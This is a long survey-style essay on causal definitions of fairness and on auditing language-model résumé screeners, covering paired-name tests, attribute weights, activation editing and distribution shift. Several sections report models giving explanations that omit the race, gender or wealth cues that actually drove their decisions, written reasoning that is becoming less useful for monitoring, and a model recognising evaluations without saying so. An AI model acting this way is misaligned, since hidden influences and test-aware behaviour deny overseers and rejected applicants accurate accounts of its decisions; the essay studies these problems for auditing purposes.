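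Nilforoshan and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. For almost every distribution of applicants, every policy that satisfies counterfactual equalised odds has an alternative that strongly dominates it. The same is true of counterfactual fairness and of path-specific fairness, which forbids the protected attribute to influence the decision along chosen arrows of the graph. "Almost every" here means, roughly, that exceptions are as rare as hitting one exact point on a line at random. The theorem assumes that applicants' values u(x) are spread out smoothly instead of bunching at a few levels.

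A weaker definition, counterfactual predictive parity, does not always lead to dominated policies. It requires only that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it does lead to dominated policies in a common situation, where the under-represented group has a lower average chance of graduating and the chances in each group follow a standard family of bell-like curves.

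Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the results with 100,000 simulated applicants. In the simulation, race influences educational opportunities, which influence both preparation for college and the score on an admissions test. The committee sees only race and test score. For each definition, the researchers calculate the best policy that satisfies it, using λ = 1/4. In every case, another policy produces more graduates and admits more students from the under-represented group.

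Counterfactual fairness did worst, along with a path-specific version that blocked the route from race through opportunities and test scores. Both forced the college to hold a lottery. To see why, write d(x) for the chance of admission of an applicant with race and score x. Fairness requires this chance to stay the same, on average, if the applicant's race had been different:

d(x) = Σ d(x′) × P(the applicant would have had x′ in the other group)

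The sum runs over every possible score x′ in the other group. By the formula, the highest chance of admission that any applicant has is an average of chances in the other group. None of those chances can be higher, so every chance in the average must equal the maximum. In the example, an applicant with any given score might have had any other score if their race had been different, so the average includes everyone in the other group, and they must all have the maximum chance. Applying the formula to the rest of that applicant's own group gives them the same chance. A college with places for a quarter of its applicants would have to admit each with probability 0.25, whatever their score.

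The college could select on an added feature that race doesn't influence, but that feature may be a strange basis for admission. For example, if the committee also knew each applicant's age, it could admit people by age but would still have to ignore their scores.

In the club example, a counterfactually fair employer can still select on training and so does not have to hold a lottery. But if training centres had turned away people from group 0, a counterfactually fair employer who saw only group, training and membership would have to hold a lottery.

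The lottery result depends on how scores vary. If being in the advantaged group added exactly c points to every applicant's score, the college could satisfy the definition by setting that group's cut-off c points higher. One of the models that Kusner and colleagues fitted to the law-school data assumes such a shift. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, since race probably affects people's scores in different ways.

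### What a fair prediction is for

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, answers complaints of this general kind without discussing the theorem. Silva, another of the researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, describes it as a filter on the information that a prediction may use. A college could make the most accurate prediction the filter allows, then consider other aims when deciding whom to admit, such as a minimum intake of students from a particular background. Silva argues that anyone who expects the filter alone to allocate places well has misunderstood it.

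Separating prediction from decision gives the college more freedom, but it weakens the promise to applicants, who care about the decision. If only an intermediate prediction is counterfactually fair, the final decision may not be. Silva admits that the original paper sometimes used "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably. And if filtering the test score leaves nothing that predicts graduation, the college has little information on which to base its decision.

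Silva gives a better answer when discussing who bears the consequences of failure. Suppose customers' prejudice makes a minority business owner more likely to default on a loan. A bank that predicts defaults accurately will refuse the loan and may think it is protecting the owner from debt. Silva would have public or charitable funds share the risk, and would let disadvantaged students who struggle on a demanding course move quickly to a more suitable one. Such measures change the consequences that the critics' calculation depends on.

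The theorem also doesn't cover values that its formula can't express. Someone who thinks it wrong to reject an applicant because of a score that injustice has lowered can't express that view by choosing a value of λ. They might accept having fewer graduates for the sake of fairness, but they would also have to accept having fewer students from the group that suffered the injustice, which is much harder to defend.

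The critics' position also raises a legal problem for employers. Policies that no other policy dominates generally use a different cut-off for each group, which disparate-treatment law forbids.

*Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (Beigang, 2020) proposes a weaker definition. Beigang's example is a transport department that tests driving ability before it issues licences. A severe visual impairment is a protected attribute and makes people worse at driving, so counterfactual fairness forbids the test. Under Beigang's alternative, a protected attribute may influence a prediction no more than it influences the outcome. A college could then use test scores to the extent that race affects graduation through unequal schooling. This avoids the lottery, but it lets the college count the results of unequal schooling against applicants, which Kusner and colleagues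 wanted to prevent.

### Is it only equal selection rates?

Demographic parity requires a decision rule to select the same share of each group. Checking it requires a list of decisions but no causal graph. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness, a more elaborate definition, adds almost nothing to demographic parity.

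The first step in the argument is to show that counterfactual fairness leads to equal selection rates if people's unmeasured background factors are distributed in the same way in both groups. If a rule is counterfactually fair, each member of group 0 has the same chance of selection as they would have had in group 1. Group 0's selection rate is therefore the rate it would have had if all its members had belonged to group 1. Because background factors are distributed in the same way in both groups, this is also group 1's actual rate.

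*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) derives the same result for Berkeley, assuming no confounding. It also points out that demographic parity is subject to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole population disappears or reverses within its parts. Berkeley admitted a larger share of men than of women overall, so it fails demographic parity, and therefore counterfactual fairness, even if every department treated men and women alike.

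To show the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter take any rule with equal rates and construct a causal model around it. They treat the rule's output as an estimate of an unmeasured background factor. Because the rates are equal, this factor is independent of the group, and a rule that reports the factor is counterfactually fair in that model.

Silva rejects both halves as general claims. The first half holds only when there is no confounder. In the earlier example where region confounds religion and training, religion doesn't influence training, so selecting on training is counterfactually fair, but it selects 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. Rosenblatt and Witter note that every causal model they know of in this field leaves out causes of the protected attribute. Silva replies that researchers left them out to keep their examples simple.

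The second half fails more clearly. The employer in the earlier example evens out the club screener's selection rates by passing a random third of the non-members in group 0. A trained non-member there has a 33% chance of passing but would have had at least a 67% chance in group 1, so the rule is counterfactually unfair even though the rates are equal. Kusner and colleagues had given a similar reason for not relying on averages, since a rule could discriminate strongly against half of a group and strongly in favour of the other half.

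Silva gives a subtler example without added randomness. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve in each group, and a college rates applicants by how many standard deviations they are above their own group's average. The ratings then have the same distribution in both groups, but whether they are counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's score in one group and the score they would have had in the other. If ρ = 1, the ratings are fair. An applicant rated 2 would have had an average rating of 2ρ in the other group, which is only 1 if ρ = 0.5. Nobody observes the same person in both groups, so ρ cannot be estimated from any data.

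Silva argues that Rosenblatt and Witter mistake a mathematical construction for a real cause in their proof. Calling a rule's output a background factor doesn't make it something that shaped the applicant's life. They do say that they choose the causal model themselves, and they acknowledge that equal rates may not be enough once someone else has specified one. They have proved that every rule with equal rates is counterfactually fair in *some* model, which needn't be the true one.

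Rosenblatt and Witter also compared three causal methods with simple procedures that adjust each group's scores to the same distribution. On the law-school data and other datasets, two of the simple procedures did better on fairness, accuracy and speed, and kept the order of applicants within each group. Silva objects that one of the three supposedly causal methods only deleted race and sex from the data, which is the approach that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace. They used it because the original version needs features that race and sex don't influence, which they thought almost never exist.

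Silva is right that the two definitions differ, but the difference often lies in quantities like ρ, which Silva accepts nobody can test by experiment. An auditor who is confident that there is no confounding can use unequal selection rates as evidence that a rule is counterfactually unfair, but equal rates would not show that it is fair, even with more data of the same kind.

### What each objection leaves standing

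If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, researchers can no longer divide a gap between men and women into direct and indirect effects, or ask how one person would have fared as the other sex. They can still ask whether training improves performance, because training is a change an employer could make. The theorem about improvement and gaming still holds, since it doesn't involve protected groups. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal graphs of sex and race with diagrams of the practices that make up each category, so that people can debate which of those practices a decision may build on. A rejected applicant could then challenge the club screener by showing what the club means for the two groups.

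If the consequences matter most, causal reasoning is needed to predict the effects of decisions rather than to define fairness. The formula that Nilforoshan and colleagues use includes a causal quantity, the chance that an applicant would graduate *if admitted*. Past records show this only for applicants the college admitted, who may differ from those it rejected. An employer has the same problem with applicants it never hired. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend that decision-makers estimate these effects and state openly how much they value diversity, but concede that both tasks are difficult.

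If counterfactual fairness mostly means equal rates across groups, an auditor often doesn't need a causal graph, provided there is no confounding and every path from the protected attribute counts as unfair. An employer who defends some of those paths as a business necessity still needs a graph to separate them from the rest.

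## The case for experiments on the model itself

Some researchers set aside causal graphs of society and experiment on the screener. Although nobody can rerun an applicant's life as a member of another group, anyone with access to a language model can give it the same résumé twice with one line changed. Any difference between the two scores must come from that line or from randomness in how the model picks its words. The experimenter doesn't need to know what race is or why people join the club.

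Economists ran similar experiments on employers long before anyone screened résumés with language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that distinctively White names brought 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). An employer would probably notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so human studies usually compare averages over applications that also differ in other ways. A model that keeps no memory between runs can score the same résumé under both names.

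### One résumé, two versions

Write Yᵢ(1) for the score of résumé i with some detail, and Yᵢ(0) for its score without that detail. Over n résumés,

average effect = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Suppose an auditor scores five résumés with and without the club, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 6.

| Résumé | Score with the club | Score without it | Difference | Interview? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
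| A | 7 | 5 | 2 | Only with the club |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 | Either way |
| C | 8 | 7 | 1 | Either way |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | Neither way |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | Neither way |

The average effect on the score is (2 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 2)/5 = 1 point. The club also raises the interview rate from 40% to 60%, but it changes the outcome only for A. E gains as many points but still misses the cut-off. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor can score each version several times and use the mean.

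Editing résumés avoids an error that comes from comparing real applicants. In the earlier club example, a screener that selects only on training passes 80% of members and 20% of non-members, because most members have training. Comparing the two groups shows a gap of 60 percentage points, although the screener doesn't use club membership. The paired test correctly gives an effect of zero for this screener, and 100 percentage points for the one that selects on membership itself.

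Gao and colleagues ran this test on fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview, and the researchers set it to always give its most probable answer.

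With yes-or-no answers, a pair contributes nothing to the average if both profiles get the same answer. If b pairs favour the White name and c favour the Black name, the effect is (b − c)/n. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

If names made no systematic difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should split about evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test measures the departure from an even split as (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of pairs that differ in each direction. The result here is about 186, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level. The average also understates how often the names mattered, since the two profiles got different answers in 5.8% of pairs.

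Of the thirteen newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured White names. Two of the nine gaps are no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that the later training developers use to make models behave acceptably first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. The audit's results fit that explanation but don't test it, because the models differ in many other ways and only one dates from 2023.

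### Changing the qualifications

A screener that passed everybody would do perfectly on a test that changes only the candidate's name, so an auditor must also check that the score changes when something relevant changes. Castleman and colleagues test both, using some pairs of résumés built so that one candidate is better and others in which the candidates are equally qualified. In their terms, a screener has criterion validity if it picks the better candidate and discriminant validity if it declines to choose between equally qualified ones.

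A model can do well on one measure and much worse on the other. On software jobs, Google's Gemma 3 12B picked the better résumé in 96% of unequal pairs but declined to choose in only 37% of equal pairs. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B picked the better résumé less often, in 72% of pairs, but declined to choose between equals in 96%. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 94% on both measures.

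Small differences in qualifications were harder to detect. When the résumés differed in three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one 99% of the time. When they differed in one, it did so 87% or 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o-mini did so only 50% or 59% of the time. For the typical model, 93% of errors were refusals to choose and 7% were choices of the worse candidate. Castleman and colleagues consider refusals less harmful, which is true if a person then reads both résumés, but many real systems don't allow a refusal.

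The pairs of equally qualified candidates also included signals of race and gender, either through names or through entries such as an award from a professional association for a particular group. When the signal was an award or membership, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. When the models had to choose one candidate, they generally chose White men least often, although GPT-5 was close to even.

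Most of these résumés were synthetic. On anonymised real ones from an online forum, criterion validity fell by 9 percentage points on average, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The percentages are therefore probably too favourable as estimates of real-world performance, but the comparison between models is more reliable.

### The weight of each attribute

A paired test measures the effect of one detail. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model relies on each of many details. It uses a full factorial design, with every possible combination of the chosen attributes. The researchers, who worked at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, built 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 project descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated each of the 172,800 combinations of profile and project three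 times, on a ten-point scale, for the developer's chance of being hired.

In real data, experienced developers tend to charge more, so an analyst may struggle to separate the effect of experience from that of price. When every combination occurs equally often, experience and price are uncorrelated, and a simple regression can estimate the effect of each:

score = score of the reference profile + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

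Each x is 1 if the profile differs from the reference in a particular way and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of that difference. The reference is a man with a European name, a master's degree and a close match to the project. The table gives the largest weight found for each of several attributes.

| Departure from the reference profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
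| No reputation on the platform | −1.19 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.69 |
| Daily rate away from the client's target | −0.52 |
| Wants remote work when the project is on site | −0.50 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Woman's European name | +0.002 |
| Man's Arabic name | +0.001 |

The last two effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero. This weighted sum accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, so the screener behaves almost as if it added up points, whatever it computes internally.

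An average effect of zero can conceal effects that cancel out. When everything else matched the project, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026. But the penalty for inexperience was 0.071 smaller with an Arabic name, so the name slightly raised an inexperienced candidate's score. The penalty for having no reputation was 0.068 larger. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. That seems too strong for differences of this size, since 0.071 is about 3% of the penalty for inexperience.

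The design is also less realistic, because combinations that are rare among real freelancers count as much as common ones. The weights are specific to one task. When the researchers asked the model to rank candidates side by side, it relied more on skills and on social and demographic characteristics.

### Checking the stated reason

Screeners often give a reason with the score, but reading it can't replace running thousands of tests, even though the tests take much more work. Some reasons are plainly false. Castleman and colleagues found models that acknowledged two candidates were equally qualified and then preferred one for "better formatting", although the formatting was similar. A reason can also be true of the résumé and still have no influence on the decision, and only an experiment can reveal that.

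In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with some relevant strengths. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left the rest unchanged, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and usually cited traits or skills, but none mentioned gender.

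Their measure of faithfulness compares two numbers for each concept in a question, such as age or gender. One is the concept's causal effect. They edit the question to change that concept alone, collect new answers, and calculate how far the distribution of answers has moved, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. For gender in the nursing example, it comes to

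0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

The other number is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. For gender, that share is zero. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in a question. It is near 1 if explanations mostly mention the concepts with large effects, and negative if they mostly mention those with small effects.

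Another of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but none of its explanations mentioned it. The tasks the men were doing and the event itself each had an effect of 0.03; every explanation mentioned the tasks, and none mentioned the event. The correlation over these three pairs of numbers is −0.5. Matton and colleagues estimate −0.34 because their statistical model also uses the other questions, and the uncertainty range includes positive scores.

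The bake-sale question comes from a set that Turpin and colleagues designed in 2023, when they showed that models' explanations could hide the influence of stereotypes. On 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the models' ranking means little. On 30 medical questions, the scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50.

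The type of omission matters more than the score. GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid what looked like the effect of safety training. GPT-4o declined to choose between the two men, citing the question's ambiguity, but it often did choose once the researchers removed the details about the men's wealth, even though the question was still just as ambiguous. A good score doesn't rule out a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question, although wealth clearly affected its answers and only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth.

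The method relies on a second language model to edit the questions, and that model sometimes makes mistakes. The method also assumes that each concept can change without the others, which isn't true when concepts are closely connected.

### Bias that the reasoning leaves out

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests for the same problem in résumé screening. The researchers gave models real résumés with different names and instructed them not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept the gaps small. The researchers then added details that a real prompt might contain, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, interview rates in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over White candidates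 by 6% to 9%. Across all the models and settings, race and gender gaps reached 12%.

The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in the company's description were responsible, but removing those phrases made little difference. Asking the models to reason in writing before deciding removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

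Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender there either. An employer who checked the screener by reading its reasons would have found nothing wrong.

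These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be harder to check in this way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding concerns hiring, but a model that needs less written reasoning to reach an answer can more easily omit what influenced that answer.

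### Editing the activations

Between reading a résumé and producing a score, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to these can intervene on them directly. Karvonen and Marks ran four open models on texts about people of different races and genders, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages, after some scaling, gives a direction u along which the groups differ. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

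v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the two groups average 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2, and an activation at 2.7 moves to 2. The part of v at right angles to u stays the same. The researchers made this edit at every layer of the model and for every fragment of text.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5% in every setting, and typically to less than 1%. It also worked on résumés without names, where the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, the models had favoured candidates connected to two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over those connected to Georgetown and Emory. Removing names, the usual remedy, would not have closed that gap.

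The edit lowered scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the position along u to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks also found that the first edit hardly changed the overall acceptance rate in settings without bias, but that doesn't show that the edited models still picked the better candidates. To find out, someone would have to repeat a test like Castleman and colleagues' on them. An employer who uses a model through a vendor's website can't make such an edit.

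Another approach translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training, and they sometimes revealed user traits, such as gender, that the model had inferred from context.

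Such a tool might show that a screener had inferred an applicant's race from a college. Showing that the inference changed the score would still require an edit or a paired test, because a model can represent a fact without using it. The tool's descriptions can also include false claims and depend on which layer of the model the researcher examines, according to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models become more capable.

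### What the tests miss

A paired test establishes that changing the name changed the score, but not which association with the name caused the change. A name can also suggest age or social class, which is part of the earlier dispute over what a name change alters. Karvonen and Marks concede a similar point about colleges, which also signal prestige and region. They reply that their edit reduced the college gap despite being derived from separate data about race. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because a direction learned partly from names may include other things those names suggest. An auditor can narrow the possibilities by using many names for each group and stating details such as the year of graduation on every résumé. The ambiguity may matter little to a rejected applicant, who has a fair complaint about being rejected for a name whichever association caused it.

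A more serious problem is that a test covers only the details somebody thought to change. The club screener never uses names, so a name test would find no effect, but the screener still selects 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. To discover why, an auditor would have to test the effect of club membership and also know that the two groups join the club at different rates. Running the model can't reveal those rates, because they are a fact about society. Path-specific audits are meant to trace such routes, but they need a causal graph.

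An auditor also cannot test every input. Twenty details that a résumé may or may not include produce more than a million combinations, even before any change to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a few lines about the company to the prompt brought back a bias that had appeared solved in earlier tests. A model may also respond differently to a test than to real applicants. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations of Claude Opus 4.6, they found signs that the model had recognised some situations as evaluations without mentioning it in its output. A model could conceivably recognise synthetic résumés as a test in the same way.

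Even a complete list of weights would not show which of them are justified. Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered the scores of freelancers who charged less than the client offered. One of its explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". But the profiles stated each person's years of experience, and the experiment made low rates equally common at every level of experience, so a low rate carried no information about it. Among real freelancers, a low rate might mean that someone does poor work, is new to the platform or needs money quickly. To find out, the marketplace would have to check how well its cheaper freelancers had done their projects.

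## Whether causal features predict better

If cheaper freelancers did worse work, a marketplace that wanted only accurate predictions could use the daily rate to predict quality, whether or not the rate affects quality. Advocates of causal methods reply that such a correlation may fail in another region or year, while causal features keep predicting well. If they are right, even employers who don't care about accountability should prefer causal features. The claim rests on a sound theorem but has held up poorly on real data.

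### The worst-case argument

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Researchers call each population or setting a domain. Suppose the same mechanism produces an outcome Y in every domain:

Y = f_causal(direct causes of Y) + ε

Here ε is random noise. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), recall a known result about predictors f_θ with adjustable weights θ:

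θ_causal = arg min_θ max_Q E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(X))]

X stands for the features, the loss measures the size of an error, and E_Q is the average in domain Q. The maximum covers every domain someone could create by setting the variables other than Y to fixed values, however extreme. The formula means the weights of the true mechanism have the smallest worst-case error.

For a linear predictor and squared errors, the proof is short. If someone sets the other variables to the values a, the average error is

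[f_causal(a) − f_θ(a)]² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the predictor gives some weight to a feature that doesn't influence the outcome. Pushing that feature to more and more extreme values changes the prediction but not the outcome, so the error grows without limit. A wrong weight on a real cause does the same damage. Only the causal weights make the squared term zero for every a, which leaves an error of σ² everywhere.

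The guarantee requires the mechanism to be the same in every domain, and often it isn't. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less so in California. The features also have to include every direct cause, because a missing cause becomes part of the noise and may itself vary between domains. Only the features may change between domains. Finally, the guarantee is about error under the worst possible disturbance. When disturbances are mild, as they probably are for an employer who opens an office in the next town, a predictor that also uses correlational features can have a much smaller error.

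### Sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the claim on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task used a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature. They sorted the features by hand, using published research and, for intensive-care data, a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. A wider set, the "arguably causal" features, adds those that plausibly influence the outcome or might both influence it and depend on it. Five tasks also had features that were probably effects of the outcome.

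| | Income | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Employed adult earns at least $56,000 | Person is unemployed |
| New domain | New England | People without a high-school diploma |
| Causal features | 4: age, sex, race, place of birth | 11: the same four, plus ancestry, birth abroad and disabilities |
| Arguably causal features, including the causal ones | 15, among them education, occupation and hours worked | 21, among them occupation, marital status and having recently given birth |
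| Effects of the outcome | 3, such as public insurance for people on low incomes | 3, such as weeks worked in the past year |
| All features | 23 | 26 |

For each set of features, they trained up to 23 kinds of model, including collections of decision trees, neural networks and methods designed to find causal relationships. They tuned each model using only data from the training domains, then measured its accuracy in those domains and in the new one. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

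Predictors that used all the features were the most accurate on all 16 tasks, within statistical error, both inside and outside the training domain. In New England, the plotted accuracies for predicting income range from about 60% to just over 80%, with the highest accuracy coming from all the features. For unemployment, they range only from about 95% to 96%, because most people have jobs and a program that ignored the features would score highly. On seven tasks, predictors limited to causal features did little better than always guessing the most common outcome.

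On seven tasks, causal predictors lost significantly more accuracy than predictors with all features when they moved to a new domain. They lost less on only one task, hospital mortality, where they predicted the majority outcome for everyone.

On all five tasks that included effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain, although on two of the tasks the effects alone did extremely badly. The special causal methods never beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features on most tasks. The only task where some of them beat the full set was predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, and those sets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

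Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) reused the same sorting on eight of the datasets in *When Shift Happens*, which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as *When Shifts Happen*. They report that a neural network, apparently using all the features, was 82.9% accurate inside the training domain and 81.5% outside it on income, and 97.3% and 96.0% accurate on unemployment. The next table gives their averages over the eight datasets for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

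| Features | Accuracy inside the training domain | Accuracy outside it | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

The large loss comes from keeping only the near-certain causes. With the wider set, accuracy in the new domain falls by 0.3 points. For three of the other four methods that Reddy and colleagues tried, the wider set did slightly better than the full set. But the wider set contains about four fifths of the features in these datasets, so leaving out the rest was unlikely to matter much.

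### Why the extra features helped

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the study didn't meet the theorem's conditions. They took the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal predictors and predictors that used all features, and checked how much each feature's relationship with the outcome changed between domains. Many features labelled causal were among those whose relationships changed the most, including race and place of birth in the income data. The relationships of many other features hardly changed, so a predictor that used all features had reliable information that the causal predictor lacked.

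They conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. A third possibility is that the causes are real but their effects vary. Race influences income largely through how other people behave, and that behavior may differ between New England and elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theorem either. They argue that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these, and the reply gives more evidence for that.

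Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders. In one of their simulations, a hidden variable U influences a feature X and the outcome Y:

X = 0.3U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. But where U is higher by one, X is higher by 0.3 on average and Y is lower by 1.7. A model trained only on X, using data from places where U differs widely, will predict that Y falls as X rises, so it gets the direction of X's effect wrong even though X is a cause of Y. When the researchers added features that U influences but that do not affect Y, the error in new domains fell.

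In hiring, U might be the quality of local schools, which could affect both who takes a training course and how well they later work. An applicant's postcode carries information about the schools, though it doesn't make anyone better at the job. It may also be a proxy for race. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a model can exploit sensitive information in this way, and limit their advice to cases where the differences between domains don't involve sensitive information.

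Their evidence for hidden confounding in the real data is weaker than their evidence from the simulation. They infer confounding from changes between domains in the features, the outcomes and the relationship between them, but a change in the mechanism itself could produce the same pattern.

### When the correlation changes enough

Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case that favours the causal predictor. The outcome is

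y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal ones, and a and b are fixed weights. In the training data s = 1. With s still at 1 in the new domain, the predictor with all the features wins, and with s = −1, which reverses the non-causal relationship, the causal predictor wins.

The equation also gives results for the cases in between. If the features are independent and have mean zero, and the non-causal part has the same variance as the noise, the average squared errors are as follows.

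| s in the new domain | Causal feature only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

The non-causal relationship can lose up to half its strength before the causal predictor becomes the better choice. In the equation, though, r and x contribute to y in the same way, except that x's weight never changes. The simulation therefore shows that stable features predict better than unstable ones. It assumes that the causal feature is the stable one, which was not true of race and place of birth in the income data.

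A test can't reveal any advantage of causal features if its domains differ too little, which makes it misspecified as a test of causal learning. Machlanski and colleagues cite a 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, whose condition of "spurious correlation reversal" illustrates how large the shift between domains may have to be. This argument is a fair defence of the theorem, but it gives an employer little reason to expect such a shift. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features predicted better only when the shift was strong and changed nothing but the effects of the outcome.

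Correlations can change that much when someone intervenes. In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, Pichler and Hartig (2023) simulated the prediction of lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. Models with all three features did best on data like the training data. Models with only smoking and diet did better on a simulated randomised trial, in which lung volume no longer varied with smoking as it had in the training data. This was because including lung volume had distorted the estimated effect of smoking.

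Nastl and Hardt describe a medical case where a decision based on a correlation would have changed that correlation. In the 1990s, researchers used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients would be safe at home. Others later pointed out that patients with asthma had died less often than average because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home because of their lower death rate would have removed the treatment that produced it.

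An employer could make the same mistake. Suppose it has always given extra mentoring to hires without a degree, and they have done better than graduates as a result. A screener trained on its records would favour people without degrees, but their advantage would disappear if the employer ended the mentoring. Correlations are also likely to weaken when applicants learn what the screener rewards and set out to acquire it.

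### What a causal restriction costs an employer

Once an employer knows every direct cause of good work, a correlational feature such as club membership adds nothing to the prediction, unless it is an effect of the work. Correlational features help because some causes are missing or badly recorded. Résumés contain little information about motivation or the manager a new hire will get, so using only causal features will usually make predictions somewhat less accurate as long as conditions stay roughly the same. It protects the employer when a correlation weakens a lot or reverses, provided the causes keep the same effects.

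On average, XGBoost makes about 71 more wrong predictions per 1,000 people in a new domain with the narrow causal set than with all the features, and about three more with the wider set. In hiring, some of those errors would be rejections of qualified applicants. A clear explanation does little to make up for a wrongful rejection, so accountability can hardly justify the narrow set if the difference is anything like that large. A few extra errors per 1,000 are acceptable, though, if applicants get reasons they can dispute and act on.

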